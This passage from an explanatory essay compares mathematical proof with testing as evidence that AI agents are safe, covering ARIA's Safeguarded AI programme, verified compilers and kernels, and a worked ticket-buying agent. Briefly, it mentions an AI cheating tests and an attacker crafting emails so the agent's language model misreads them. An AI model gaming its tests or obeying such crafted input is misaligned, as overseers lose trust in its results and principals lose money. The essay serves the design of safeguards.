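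Dickson also complains that supporters of these methods expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that this misrepresents *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. Ammann distinguishes a proof that something never happens from a proof that its probability is at most, say, 1%. Dickson grants that rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal, but finds an estimated 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a guarantee of making none.

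In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for testing software, argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Both points are right, and they conflict less than they seem to. A proof adds a good deal when the principal can state and check the assumptions, as with a payment provider, but very little when all the uncertainty is in those assumptions.

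Even if a proof's assumptions are accurate, the machine in use might not be the one the proof covers. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine has exactly the circuits the proof describes, or how someone chatting with an AI over the internet would know which system is answering. The Airlock addresses part of this, because both parties can verify which software it is running. Dickson expects proofs about physical machines to need intensive, continuous inspections.

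### What happened to the UK's programme

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Ammann now directs it. According to her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for releasing powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

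ARIA has since cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected it to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the plan to developing open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

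ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from some teams to build and verify security-critical components and from others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

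The change moves the programme towards software, where both sides expect proofs to work, so the programme is unlikely to settle their disagreement about people and biology before it ends. The change doesn't prove that Dickson was right about the physical world, because ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its main reason for it and still hopes to return to energy, transport and medicine.

### The record of verified software

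Software has the longest record of how proofs hold up in practice. The best comparison with testing comes from compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. A faulty compiler can introduce an error into a correct program. Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

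CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges programs to make them faster. CompCert's proof covers this stage, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs there in about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations. The bugs they found were outside the proof. Six were in the part that first reads the program, which nobody had verified. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

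Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested and reviewed the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to its surroundings. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, though they looked for them specifically.

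MIT's lecture notes on this work, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification can leave open whether the system may carry out the same request twice. If the request is to pay a hotel €900, the verified system could pay €1,800 without violating its specification.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-known verified program. A kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices, so a fault in it can expose every other program. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C match its specification. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by comparing the compiled program with the C code.

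Ammann reports that seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams in a US military research programme, including attacks on a real helicopter. But the proof still depends on an assumption about hardware, which is a serious limitation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

In all these cases, the proofs were valid, and the faults were in their assumptions. Researchers found those faults by running the systems and reading the unverified code. Sometimes they can then extend the proof to cover them. After Yang and colleagues reported their bugs, Leroy extended CompCert's proof to more of the stage that had contained the six mistranslations. But every proof eventually depends on something that nobody can verify by logic, such as a memory chip or another company's server, and that people can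 check only by observation.

Testing can also miss bugs. By 2019, John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, could run a million tests overnight on LLVM, a major unverified compiler, without finding a fault. LLVM may have had few bugs left, or only few of the kind that Csmith's programs can trigger. CompCert's proof covers every valid program, including those that Csmith would never generate.

### AI has made proofs cheaper, but not assumptions

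For decades, the main objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. Klein's team spent about two person-years designing and writing seL4 and about 20 on the proof, including the time spent building tools. Ammann observes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

Language models can now do much of this work. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. A language model has to write a program that meets the specification, together with whatever the verifier needs to confirm it. These are the success rates in three languages:

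| Language | Specifications met |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The best success rate on the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results are from models older than today's, but most of the programs are far smaller than an operating-system kernel.

The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects false proofs. Dalrymple adds that it is harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because the AI must prove that its program works in all cases.

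However, faster proofs do not reduce the rest of the work. Suppose it takes 80 days to prove a payment system correct by hand, ten to write its specification and ten to check its assumptions about the bank. If AI reduced the 80 days to nothing, the total would fall from 100 days to 20, but no further progress in proving could reduce the remaining 20. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help with that too, for example by suggesting cases that a specification overlooks, but no proof checker can confirm that its suggestions are right.

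Making proofs easier to produce also does little for trained agents. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a language model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that AI writes and verifies. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs can compete with machine learning at what it does best.

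### Proof and test compared

| | Proof | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every case in the model | The cases tried, and others like them if the sample is representative |
| What it assumes | Fidelity, adequacy and a sound proof checker | The tests resemble the job, the agent behaves the same in both, and the judge recognises a bad result |
| Cost | Falling for the proof itself, still high for the specification and assumptions | Low at first, but ten times as many clean tests for a failure rate ten times lower |
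| Typical failure | A fault in an assumption or an unverified part | A rare case, or an attack, that nobody tried |
| Effect of changing the agent | A proof about the agent's program needs redoing, but a proof about an Airlock still holds | The old results may no longer apply, so the tests need repeating |

The last row matters a great deal for agents built on language models, which developers replace every few months. Dantas and colleagues add that the guarantees from runtime checks so far cover only single steps or short sequences.

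### A combined argument for the ticket buyer

A principal can divide the case for an agent into separate claims and support each with the method that suits it. Suppose a language model reads the principal's emails and reports whether each meeting is provisional. The three-rule program then decides what to do, and a payment ledger limits spending to €300 a month.

| Claim | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
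| In all eight states, the principal prefers no other available option to the one the rules select | Proof | Model checking |
| The limits in the ledger never add up to more than €300 a month | Proof | A checked proof for each payment |
| The installed program is the verified one | Test | Comparing the two files |
| The agent can't pay except through the ledger | Test | Attempts by experts to get round it |
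| The provider refuses charges above a card's limit | Test | Trial overcharges |
| The language model correctly reports which meetings are provisional | Test | 3,000 emails without an error |
| The ticket site sells what it lists | Test | 6,000 listings without an error |
| The ranking is the principal's own | Test | The principal's choices in new situations |

If the other claims are true, the agent can choose wrongly only because of a misread email or a false listing. By the rule of three, the probability of a misread email is at most 0.1% and that of a false listing is at most 0.05%, each with 95% confidence. The principal can therefore be at least 90% confident that the agent chooses wrongly in at most 0.15% of bookings. The real figure is probably lower, since a misread email makes no difference when no fixed ticket is on sale.

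A principal who wanted only this figure could get it with less work by testing. If the whole agent made 2,000 representative trial bookings without a mistake, that would establish the same limit of 0.15% with 95% confidence. The trials would also catch faults that nobody had thought to list as a claim.

The combined argument is more useful than the trial bookings when something changes. If the principal switches to a new language model, they have to repeat the email test but can keep the proof about the rules. With only the trial bookings, they would have to start again.

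The proof also offers some protection against attackers. Someone who learned how to word an email so that the language model misread it could make the agent buy the wrong ticket every time, and tests on 3,000 ordinary emails and 2,000 ordinary bookings would not reveal this. But as long as the claims about the ledger and the provider are true, the attacker could not make the agent spend more than €300 a month.

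The invoice-paying agent needs a different design, because a single mistake could cost €2 million. Its threshold was one failure in a million payments, so testing how well it reads invoices would require about 3 million invoices without an error. The company could instead let it pay only suppliers whose bank details a clerk has confirmed, and prove that the payment program pays no one else. A misread invoice might then send too much money to a genuine supplier, who could return it, but the agent could not pay a fraudster unless the clerk had approved the fraudster's account.
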